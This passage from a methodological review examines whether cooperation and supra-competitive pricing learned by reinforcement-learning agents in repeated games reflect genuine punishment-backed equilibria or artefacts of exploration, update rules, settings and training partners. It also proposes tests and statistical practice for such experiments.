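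The result covers agents that explore every action at a similar rate. It does not cover the Boltzmann policy that Goll and colleagues used, in which an agent seldom tries an action it badly undervalues. Xu and Zhao cite work by Arthur Dolgopolov showing that, under that policy, mutual cooperation can be the long-run outcome of some Prisoner's Dilemmas. A claim about the long run therefore has to specify how the agents explore.

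In simulations, the time to reach the Nash equilibrium grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Xu and Zhao attribute the delay to exploration. Suppose a seller's best price has a Q-value of 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the seller tries a very low price that earns only 0.1, the Q-value of that price is updated towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, although charging it forever would be worth only 1. The update is this high because 4.5 of the 4.6 comes from assuming that the seller will return to the better price.

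Sellers that undercut each other eventually reach such overvalued low prices, earn less than they estimated and return to higher prices. Each cycle corrects some of the inflated estimates, but further exploration inflates them again. Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk with steps towards or away from the equilibrium. The expected time to reach the equilibrium grows in proportion to the distance if steps towards it are more likely, and exponentially with the distance if steps away are more likely.

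Preventing at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices made steps towards the equilibrium more likely, and the simulations then converged in a manageable time. Raising the learning rate did not reliably speed up convergence. At high discount factors, the time to convergence fell, then rose, then fell again as the learning rate increased.

Faster learning can also lead to collusion sooner. Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, in which one neural network sets prices while another estimates their value. Pairs of these algorithms could reach collusive prices supported by punishment in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning in earlier work. If prices change hourly, that is about six years instead of more than a century. Another neural-network method reached high profits in about 5,000 periods, but its sellers kept their prices high even when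 rivals undercut them, instead of punishing the undercutting.

Frick continued training after prices stabilised, because the algorithms might still be improving their strategies. He repeatedly tested whether a seller would gain by undercutting its rival for one period. The seller would not have gained in 41% of tests after 10,000 periods, 29% after 30,000 and 36% after 50,000. The 41% is not evidence of early collusion, because prices were still close to the competitive level at that point. The rise from 29% to 36% is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

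In longer runs, sellers that had learned to punish deviations usually kept doing so, but Frick notes that they could forget once their stored experience consisted entirely of identical situations. Stable collusion can thus remove the varied experience from which sellers learned to protect it. A long run without deviations may weaken the punishments even if prices don't visibly change.

### How to run the test

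A useful test varies where the agents start as well as how long they train:

1. Train from several starting points, including random ones, very high value estimates and behaviour opposite to the pattern in question.
2. Save the agents at logarithmic checkpoints, each at a fixed multiple of the previous training time. At each checkpoint, record value estimates and possible gains from deviating as well as behaviour.
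3. Restart the agents from the supposed equilibrium, with accurate value estimates and the original learning settings.

Logarithmically spaced checkpoints suit training phases whose lengths differ by factors of ten or a thousand. If each checkpoint comes 1.5 times as late as the previous one, about 20 are enough to cover training from 1,000 to two million rounds. A phase like the exhaustion of the apples, from episode 900 to episode 1,500, would always contain at least one checkpoint. More random seeds do not make up for short runs. If cooperation usually took two million rounds to break down, ten runs of a million rounds would all look stable.

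The restart can save a lot of time. In the example of Goll and colleagues, the experimenter would set the value of cooperating to 15 and the value of defecting to 17. Each agent would then defect with probability 0.88 in the next round, so cooperation would collapse immediately instead of after two million rounds. With neural networks, experimenters can freeze the policies, train the value estimates on data that include many deviations, and then let the agents resume learning.

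If the agents abandon the pattern at once, their earlier behaviour probably depended on wrong estimates. If they stay but agents from other starting points never reach it, the pattern may be one of several equilibria, or the other agents may need more time. If they stay for a while and then leave, the pattern may still be a Nash equilibrium that learning noise can disrupt. For example, with R = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.4, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium without exploration, but it is less stable than mutual defection. In such cases, the share of time agents spend in the pattern describes their behaviour better than whether they ever leave it.

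## Checking whether exploration and update rules produce the cooperation

Longer training may show that cooperation does not last, but it does not show what sustained it. To find the cause, experimenters can change how agents explore or update their estimates while keeping the payoffs the same. Economists have taken this approach furthest, using simulated sellers that learn to set prices. They disagree about whether the threat of retaliation keeps these sellers' prices high (genuine collusion) or something else does (spurious collusion).

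### The pricing experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products that cost 1 per unit to make. In the one-round equilibrium both charge about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would maximise their joint profit. Each seller chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, remembered both prices from the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.95. Each seller's table held 3,375 Q-values, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices.

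The sellers began by setting prices at random and explored less over time. In the main experiment, they still chose at random half the time after about 173,000 rounds, but only 1% of the time after 1.15 million. A run ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues scaled profits so that 0% is the profit in the one-round equilibrium and 100% is the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 runs, the sellers averaged 85%. When the researchers varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, the average stayed between 70% and 90%. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, each seller's prices along the path the sellers followed were a best response to the other's strategy.

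Two checks suggested that the sellers were not just learning badly. Without memory, they earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, they earned 16%, of which the grid alone could explain about 12 points. As the discount factor fell further, profits rose slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor's side effect on how much weight new rewards have in the Q-values.

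### Forcing one seller to undercut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then returned to their learned strategies.

When one seller undercut the price of 1.78 that both had been charging, the other responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting cost the first seller 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

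Calvano and colleagues considered whether prices might simply be returning to a stable point after a disturbance. They thought this unlikely because, in the round after a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the forced price. That makes sense as punishment but is odd for a system returning to a stable point. They also found that retaliation was harsher at the settings where profits were higher. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the same settings could produce both high prices and large reactions without one causing the other.

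### High prices where punishment is impossible

*Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, simulated sellers for whom collusion could not be an equilibrium. Some could not base their prices on past prices, and some gave no weight to future profits. The sellers still settled on prices well above cost if they updated only the estimated value of the price they had just charged. These prices could come close to the monopoly level when sellers gave no weight to future profits. When sellers also calculated what every other price would have earned, and updated all the estimates at once, they priced competitively.

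A two-price example shows how the first kind of seller can keep charging a high price. Suppose production is free, the price is either 0.5 or 2, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A seller that undercuts alone earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so the low price is better whatever the other seller charges. Now suppose both sellers start with the same very high estimates of what each price earns, and always choose the price that looks best. They try the same prices at the same times, so each learns that the low price earns 0.625 and the high price earns 1. Both then keep charging the high price, and neither learns what undercutting alone would earn.

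In the experiments by Goll and colleagues described earlier, high starting estimates had the opposite effect and removed the long cooperative phases. Those agents kept exploring at random, so they could still discover that defecting against a cooperator earned a higher reward.

Other critics blamed exploration more generally. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that bought and sold stored electricity, and argued that imperfect exploration could explain their seemingly collusive behaviour. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that Q-learners competed harder when they explored more thoroughly. They also found that some more sophisticated algorithms could exploit the seemingly collusive ones, which would be difficult if those algorithms defended their high prices well.

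Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, proposed a more specific cause. Sellers first estimate what each price earns while their rivals are also experimenting, so the estimates can differ greatly from what those prices earn once the experimenting stops. If all the sellers stop exploring at about the same time, nobody corrects the errors, and prices can stay high. Lambin argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices.

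### The reply and its limits

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues argued that spurious collusion came from one way of exploring. They simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and for which buyers will pay up to 2. In one version, the sellers explored by choosing random prices, and did so less often over time. In the other, they had very high starting values and made no random choices, as in the simulations by Asker and colleagues. The table summarises the results, each based on 1,000 runs.

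| Sellers | Random exploration | High starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | About 1.07, the lowest available price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, discount factor near 0 | Near cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, high discount factor | High enough to earn over 80% of monopoly profit | Well above cost |

When Calvano and colleagues forced a defection, the patient sellers that had explored at random punished it. The sellers trained from high starting values did not punish it if they lacked memory or barely valued the future. The researchers concluded that random exploration leads to genuine collusion where collusion is possible and to competitive prices otherwise.

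Removing memory also makes learning much easier, which weakens the comparison. A seller without memory has 15 values to learn instead of 3,375, so it can test each one 225 times as often. The exploration schedule in the reply allows about 2,500 random moves per seller, or about 167 per price for a seller without memory. If the sellers with memory used the same schedule, they averaged less than one random move per value in their tables. Their high prices could therefore reflect limited exploration as well as the ability to punish.

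The evidence on sellers without memory also conflicts. Lambin reports that they charge high prices in a close replication of the original market, whereas Calvano and colleagues found almost no effect there. Regardless, random exploration does not guarantee competitive prices, as Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis below shows.

### Whether the punishment deters anyone

Sellers with memory react when a rival undercuts them, but what looks like punishment may be only a by-product of learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this on 1,024 pairs of sellers trained in the original market. They first confirmed the earlier result. After one seller undercut for a round, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their previous pattern in 1,006 pairs.

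They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other seller again cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed that these algorithms react to price increases as they do to price cuts. Calvano and colleagues call this puzzling but still consider the collusion genuine, since grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that the reaction to price increases does not settle whether the collusion is genuine.

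The return to high prices is equally ambiguous. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the learned strategies led back to the same prices or price cycle from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair would return after any disturbance, so the return itself is not evidence of a scheme to deter undercutting.

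Checking whether a seller could earn more by deviating is a more direct test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one seller's strategy and calculated the other's best response exactly. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. But the best deviation, which could last as long as it was profitable, raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could gain by deviating.

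These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that half of the original runs were in equilibrium along their path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that finding, but they describe the small losses reported for the other runs as one-step losses. They also trained their sellers differently, for a fixed two million steps with a restart every 10,000 steps. At least in their population, the retaliation was too weak to deter a seller that calculated its best response, so the high prices were not collusion in the strict sense.

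Retaliation might still have helped keep prices high during training. A seller that explores with single random moves mostly experiences brief price cuts, which retaliation makes unprofitable, and would rarely try the longer deviations that are profitable. Frick tested only one-round deviations, so some of the neural-network sellers whose punishments passed his test may not have been in equilibrium either.

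### How separate learners' estimates become linked

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how agents that cannot punish each other may still keep cooperating. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then split equally. With g = 1.8, each player earns 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. Defecting therefore earns 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

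Suppose that two Q-learners without memory play this game, care only about the current round and occasionally choose at random. Their behaviour can go through the following cycle:

1. While both cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating stays near 3.6. Its occasional defections earn 3.8, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises above the estimate for cooperating.
2. One agent starts to defect. The other now earns only 1.8 from cooperating, so it soon defects too.
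3. Both now earn 2 per round. They update their estimates for defecting in almost every round, so those estimates fall quickly.
4. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they rarely cooperate, and still mostly reflect rounds in which both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both agents return to it at nearly the same time.

Each agent compares what cooperation earned when both cooperated with what defection earns when both defect. It seldom cooperates with a defector for long enough to correct the comparison. The agents explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each agent's rewards depend on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

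The cycle can continue indefinitely if the agents explore too little. For agents that start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Above this rate, the agents learn to defect whatever their starting estimates. Below it, those estimates determine whether they end up mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula for the cooperative case.

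| Growth factor g | Payoff when both cooperate | Exploration rate needed to rule out cooperation | Share of time cooperation looks best if 10% of choices are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 67% | 99% |

The same kind of calculation gives a threshold of about 35% for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The thresholds do not depend on the discount factor, so even agents that count only the current round's payoff can keep cooperating.

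This need not contradict Xu and Zhao's result, described earlier, that memoryless agents with a constant but very low exploration rate spend nearly all their time at the Nash equilibrium. That result keeps the size of each update fixed and considers ever lower exploration rates, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed and consider ever smaller updates.

The link disappears if the agents update both actions after every round. Each agent then calculates what the other action would have earned against its partner's actual move. In the example, defecting always earns 0.2 more, so the difference between the two estimates moves towards 0.2. If the estimate for cooperation starts 1 higher and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for defection is higher after 18 rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents which update every action at the same relative speed learn to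 defect in any Prisoner's Dilemma. This kind of cooperation therefore requires uneven updating, and low exploration matters because it makes updating uneven.

### Simpler learners and different kinds of exploration

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, found similar effects in bandit algorithms, which keep track of the average reward from each action and ignore what the other player does. Cooperation can look better to such an agent only if its partner's moves match its own often enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is

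3h + 4d > 5

where h is the share of the agent's cooperative moves that its partner matched, and d is the share of its defections that its partner matched. If the two shares are equal, both must be above about 71%. If the partner's moves are unrelated to the agent's own, the condition can never hold, because h and d then add up to 1.

How often the agents' moves match depends on how they explore. Two agents that use the same deterministic rule and break ties the same way always make the same moves, so they only experience mutual cooperation, which earns 3, and mutual defection, which earns 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such agents always come to prefer cooperation. Agents that explore at random, but less and less over time, sometimes end up cooperating and sometimes defecting.

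Bandit agents that keep choosing at random with a constant probability always learn to defect in the long run. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners probably behave differently because they average their rewards in a different way. A bandit's estimate is a simple average, so each new reward counts for more if the agent has rarely tried that action, which helps offset the slow updating of rare actions. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives each new reward the same weight however rarely it tries the action.

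The deterministic agents do not have to be identical to cooperate. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 simulations in which both agents used the same deterministic rule, UCB, but one explored more than the other. About 41% ended in cooperation. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that sellers reached high prices when price experiments gave clear results, but prices close to the one-round equilibrium when demand was noisy.

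More exploration can make cooperation less or more likely, depending on how the exploration ends. Douglas and colleagues show that when bandits explore at random for a fixed period and then commit to one action, the probability that they end up cooperating shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer. But when exploration fades gradually, slower fading can sometimes make cooperation more likely. Early rounds of mutual defection lower the agents' estimates of the payoff from defecting, so cooperation may then look better.

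### Changing prices at different times

If cooperation depends on agents switching together, it should break down when they act at different times. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) tested this by letting two sellers change prices at random moments and varying the probability that their changes coincided.

Sellers without memory could reach high prices when they always changed prices together and explored little. When they changed prices independently, profits were close to the competitive level. In one run with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues switched from simultaneous to independent changes after 100,000 updates. The sellers had been alternating between the high and low prices, but they ended up charging the low price most of the time. When one seller returned to the high price, the other was usually still undercutting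 it, so the first quickly learned that the high price did not pay.

Sellers that saw their rival's current price kept prices high and reacted to undercutting even when they changed prices independently. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change needed to change prices together fairly often to keep profits high. With independent changes, they earned barely more than sellers that priced at random. These results, from only ten training runs per setting, suggest that coupled estimates cannot explain all the high prices, because some persist without the coordinated timing that coupling requires. But Conjeaud and colleagues identified punishment from the pattern of price reactions, not from whether the best deviation would have been unprofitable.

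### Controls for other experiments

Experimenters can run the same tests on any group of cooperating agents they can retrain. For each control, they change one feature and retrain the agents from the start.

| Change | If cooperation disappears | If cooperation persists |
|---|---|---|
| Remove memory of past moves | Punishment may have sustained it, but the agents also had less to learn | Punishment is not needed to produce it |
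| Set the discount factor to zero | Future rewards probably mattered, although learning speed also changed | The agents have failed to learn that defection pays now |
| Update all actions after every round | Outdated or linked estimates probably sustained it | Uneven updating is not the cause |
| Explore more, at random and independently | The agents may have missed profitable deviations, or noise may have disrupted a real equilibrium | Poor exploration is a less likely cause |
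| Let agents act at different times | They probably relied on switching together, unless they also lost information about each other | Coupled estimates are a less likely cause |

The table applies to games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection pays more in every single round, and not to stag hunts.

An experiment that removes the agents' memory should also reduce exploration, so that the agents test each remaining value about as often as before. Otherwise, cooperation could disappear because the agents learned better rather than because they lost their memory. For the same reason, it helps to try several learning rates when setting the discount factor to zero.

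Agents that update all actions at once can still learn genuine cooperation. If they have memory, they can learn that defecting today leads to retaliation tomorrow, provided the calculation for each untried action includes the situation it would have led to. Calvano and colleagues note that, when genuine collusion was feasible, it still emerged among Asker and colleagues' sellers that updated all prices. Such updating requires knowing the payoffs, which an experimenter does in a simulation but a firm may not. Neural networks offer a partial substitute, because each update changes the estimates for many actions. Frick's sellers used neural networks and often reached high prices, so updating one value at a time cannot be the only cause of high prices.

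The last test should be to freeze the agents' strategies and force one agent to defect. If its partner does not react, the partner is not punishing defection. If the partner reacts but a longer defection would still raise the defector's payoff, the punishment is too weak to make cooperation an equilibrium. If even the best deviation would lower the deviating agent's payoff, cooperation is an equilibrium outcome, however the agents reached it. The experimenter should also force an unusually generous move and check whether the partner reacts as it did to the defection. If it does, the reaction may still deter defection, but it is weak evidence that the agents learned it for that purpose.

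## Checking other settings, random seeds and partners

An experiment can pass every test described so far and still cover only one set of hyperparameters, a few random seeds and agents that trained together. Many games have several stable outcomes, and the settings can determine which one occurs. If a game has only one, this limitation matters little, since other settings and seeds should lead to the same outcome.

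### Three stable outcomes in one game

In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026), Geng, Barfuss and colleagues studied actor-critic agents, which, like Frick's pricing algorithms, have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future rewards. Such agents always end up defecting in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so Geng and colleagues used a version with a rich and a poor state. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b₁ in the rich state, but only b₂ in the poor one. The next round is in the rich state if both players cooperate, and in the poor state otherwise.

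Without an extra reward for randomness, the agents can settle on one of three patterns. The last column assumes c = 1, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 2.

| Pattern | Rich state | Poor state | Stable when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Always | At any γ |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | γ > c/b₁ | γ above 0.25 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ above 0.5 |

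The state takes the place of memory here. Under grim trigger, one defection sends both players to the poor state, where they defect forever and earn nothing. With γ = 0.6, defecting in the rich state is worth 4 in the example, while continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − 0.6), or 7.5. Unconditional cooperation can also be stable because a defection makes the next round poorer, even if neither player punishes the other.

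All three patterns are equilibria. Geng and colleagues prove that a pattern without randomness is stable exactly when the chosen action has the higher long-run value in every state, so neither agent can gain by deviating. Above γ = 0.5 in the example, the starting policies therefore determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Pairs that often cooperate in the rich state at first tend to end up in one of the cooperative patterns, and pairs that rarely cooperate end up defecting.

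Entropy regularisation, the bonus for random behaviour that the entropy coefficient controls, can change which starting points lead to cooperation. In the cases that Geng and colleagues plotted, a moderate bonus enlarged the basin of attraction of cooperation until it included every starting point, although the agents occasionally defected. With too large a bonus, the agents acted at random.

Agents that receive the bonus are maximising something other than the payoffs in the table, so the bonus is more than a feature of the learning process. A paper that reports no profitable deviation should therefore state whether its payoffs include the bonus.

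Geng and colleagues also tried a two-state version of matching pennies, in which the first player wins on a match in one state and the second player wins on a match in the other. Choosing each action half the time is an equilibrium at every discount factor, but the agents did not settle on it. Their policies followed closed loops at a discount factor of 0 and more complicated but predictable paths at 0.5. At 0.95 the paths were chaotic, and shifting the starting point by 0.001 eventually led to a different path.

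With an entropy bonus, the agents converged to the even mix. This is weak evidence that they had learned what earns reward, because the even mix is also the most random policy, and a large enough bonus would push agents towards it in any game.

### Noise from finite batches

The equations of Geng and colleagues assume batches so large that chance averages out. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) examined what happens when chance does not average out. Their agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, remembered only the previous round, and used an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. Of the three possible equilibria with such a memory, only win-stay, lose-shift reliably restores cooperation after a random defection.

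| How the agents update | Share of starting points that lead to win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Both switch at once to a best response | At most 1.6% |
| Gradual updates from exact averages | At most 40–50% |
| Gradual updates from finite batches | Over 80% |

The first row counts starting pairs of strategies, and the others count random starting Q-values. The result in the middle row requires learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. For the last row, Barfuss and Meylahn used batches of 2,048 and 4,096 rounds.

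They suspect that noise favours the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. In their simulations, the share of pairs in win-stay, lose-shift kept rising, while the shares in the other two equilibria rose and then fell. Meylahn and Schäfer's stability measure, described earlier, fits this explanation. One of the games has payoffs of 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating with a defector. At a discount factor of 0.99 and without exploration, the better action's Q-value is higher than the other's by at least 0.49 in win-stay, lose-shift but by only 0.2 in permanent defection. Errors in the Q-values are therefore more likely to end defection than cooperation. In a game where the gap was larger in permanent defection, the same noise should make cooperation rarer.

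Barfuss and Meylahn varied the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and found no consistent relationship between batch size and cooperation. Intermediate sizes of 3,000 to 5,000 did well when the learning and exploration rates were 0.1 or 0.2. Agents that updated after every round also came to cooperate almost always, but they needed about a million rounds instead of about 100,000. Too much exploration prevented cooperation at every batch size.

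### Deep learners with limited stock

Settings also affect agents' behaviour in games where cooperation is not an equilibrium. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) simulated two airlines that sell a limited number of seats over 20 periods before departure. The agents can see which period it is, so backward induction applies, and Friedrich and colleagues argue that charging competitive prices in every period is the only equilibrium.

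They trained two common kinds of neural-network agent: DQN, a form of Q-learning, and PPO, a policy-gradient method. On a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits), pairs of DQN agents reached 0.23 and pairs of PPO agents reached 0.43. The DQN agents cut their prices towards the end of the selling period, as if they had learned only the last few steps of the backward induction.

Friedrich and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and trained 40 pairs for each value.

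| Change | Effect on collusion | Does it change the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower learning rate | Less | No |
| Larger store of past experience (DQN) | More | No |
| More training passes, or epochs, over each batch (PPO) | More | No |
| Many parallel copies of the market for each update (PPO) | Prices stay close to competitive | No |
| Smaller stock of seats | Less | Yes |
| More selling periods | More | Yes |

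The game has only one equilibrium, so the changes in the first four rows must have affected how far the agents stayed from it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that extra passes over the same data let an agent fit its strategy more closely to its opponent, and that when an agent stores more experience, a single deviation is less likely to influence its next update. More stored experience also reduced defection in the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments described earlier, so this effect may not be specific to pricing.

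When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to deviate for a period, both agents soon returned to high prices, and the deviating agent roughly broke even over the whole episode. The threat of punishment is therefore a poor explanation for the high prices.

### When firms choose the settings

In these experiments, the researchers gave both agents the same settings. In the meta-game between competing firms, each firm would choose the settings that earn it the most, so cooperation that depends on a particular combination of settings may break down.

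Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, tested this in a market with seven prices, where the cheaper of two sellers serves all customers. Each firm chose its Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor from ten possible values each, giving 1,000 choices per firm and a million combinations. Carissimo and colleagues simulated every combination 40 times for 40,000 rounds, and took each firm's average profit over all rounds as its payoff.

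In this meta-game's only equilibrium, both firms chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor (the weight on future profits) of 0.22, and their prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The two firms' settings differed in every combination that could not be improved for both at once. Typically, one firm used high values for all three settings, while the other used low values and earned more.

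The firms counted profits in round 40,000 as much as profits in round 1, but they still did best with software that had a low discount factor, which gives little weight to future profits. An algorithm's discount factor therefore does not show how patient its owner is, because the owner chooses it strategically in the meta-game.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that stable high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they call orchestration. They also argue that no rational designer would reduce exploration over time, as most pricing experiments do. Their simulations did not test this second claim, because they included only constant exploration rates. A firm that explored for a few thousand rounds and then stopped might have earned more than any of the 1,000 options.

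The result also depends on how firms count the cost of learning. When Carissimo and colleagues instead scored the algorithms' final policies, the equilibrium moved to a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.44. Exploration costs a firm nothing under this scoring, so a firm benefits from exploring a lot.

In the study by Luo and colleagues, firms with equal costs could still collude when they chose strategically among pretrained policies. At a cost of 1 per unit, in one equilibrium both firms chose policies that had colluded in training and combined them with a high learning rate. After 10,000 rounds, their profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, where firms mixed several options, profits were about 50% of the way. A finer grid of learning rates gave similar results, so the firms did not have to agree on an exact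 value.

Collusion was weaker when firms could also choose more pessimistic starting Q-values. When the firms' costs were 0.8 and 1, the lower-cost firm chose policies that had produced little collusion in training, which helps explain why collusion largely disappeared. Calvano and colleagues found profits of about 76% of the monopoly gain with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same settings.

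### Partners from other training runs

Agents can also depend on a particular partner. Experimenters can test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If run A produced agents A1 and A2, and run B produced B1 and B2, the experimenter pairs A1 with B2 and B1 with A2, and compares the results with those of the original pairs.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) applied the test to Q-learners in a market based on the one Calvano and colleagues used. In training, pairs of sellers earned between 70% and 87% of the possible gain from collusion, depending on their costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues then froze the policies and paired sellers from runs that differed only in their random seeds. Average profits fell to about the level of the one-round equilibrium and stayed there however long the frozen policies played.

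The sellers had overfitted, learning responses that worked only with their training partners. Even two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond very differently to other prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched a seller from one such pair with a seller from another, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the price that both pairs had charged in training. If the sellers resumed learning without exploration, collusion returned, but only after a very long time.

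A failure in cross-play is not evidence that the original pairs were out of equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, one run may settle on Top and Right and another on Bottom and Left. Both are strict equilibria, but exchanging partners gives Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and both players earn zero. The same can happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if one run produced win-stay, lose-shift and the other produced the one-round-memory version of grim trigger. When these two strategies are paired, they keep cooperating if both cooperated in the previous round. After any other round, the grim-trigger player defects forever and averages 3 per round, while its partner averages only 0.5, as win-stay, lose-shift does against any constant defector.

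Because the result can depend on the previous round, a cross-play test should start from several different histories.

Success in cross-play is not evidence of equilibrium either. Eschenbaum and colleagues retrained their sellers so that each could see only its own previous price. In markets with higher costs, these sellers charged high prices in training and kept doing so with unfamiliar partners. But a frozen policy with only this information cannot react to a rival's price cut, so the threat of punishment cannot have protected these prices. Cross-play measures whether behaviour carries over to new partners, but finding out whether that behaviour is an equilibrium still requires a search for profitable deviations.

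When there is more than one kind of agent, cross-play can also separate the effect of past partners from that of present ones. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that both they and defectors consume. Agents cannot change roles and learn only where to move. The table shows how strongly the cooperators clustered, on a scale where random placement gives about 1.

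| Cooperators trained with | Tested with randomly moving defectors | Tested with trained defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors that were also learning | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Defectors that moved at random | 24.7 | 45.6 |

The trained defectors had the same policies in both rows. They reduced crowding among cooperators that had trained with learning defectors, but almost doubled it among the other cooperators. Testing them with only one group of cooperators would have led to the wrong general conclusion about their effect.

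### What to count as one observation

Zhang and Zhao's study is also a good example of how to handle the statistics. They trained ten populations per condition, each with its own random seed. They then froze the policies, so that further learning could not affect the measurements, and tested them from starting positions that had not occurred in training. When they tested a population several times, they averaged that population's results before comparing conditions.

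They averaged first because the training run is the unit of replication. Repeated tests of the same frozen policies show how those policies behave but add little information about what another training run would produce. If every run ends in either constant cooperation or constant defection, a thousand test games per run are no more informative than one. Cross-play raises the same problem. Ten runs with two agents each allow 90 pairings of a first agent with a second agent from another run, but these are not 90 independent observations.

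Zhang and Zhao estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages each draw. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. When cooperators that had trained with learning defectors met trained defectors instead of random ones, crowding fell in all ten runs. Total welfare was 45 lower on average, but the interval ran from −96 to 4, so it is unclear whether welfare really fell.

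Freezing agents is the right choice for describing what they have learned, but it is unsuitable for testing whether their continued learning sustains the behaviour, as happened in the experiment where a learner cooperated only because its exploiting partner kept changing.

### What ten out of ten establishes

Suppose that all ten training runs end in cooperation. If a fraction p of all runs with these settings would end that way, the probability of ten out of ten is p¹⁰, which is below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.741. The result therefore shows, with 95% one-sided confidence, only that at least about 74% of runs with these settings would end in cooperation.

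| Runs, all cooperating | Lower limit for the share of runs that cooperate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Passing the test of *Kant-Q* described at the beginning, which requires success under all five seeds, therefore still leaves open a failure rate of up to 45%. If one of ten runs fails, the lower limit on the success rate drops from 74% to about 61%. Barfuss and Meylahn ran 1,000 simulations per setting, which allows much more precise estimates. If 80% of those simulations cooperate, the 95% interval is roughly 77% to 82%.

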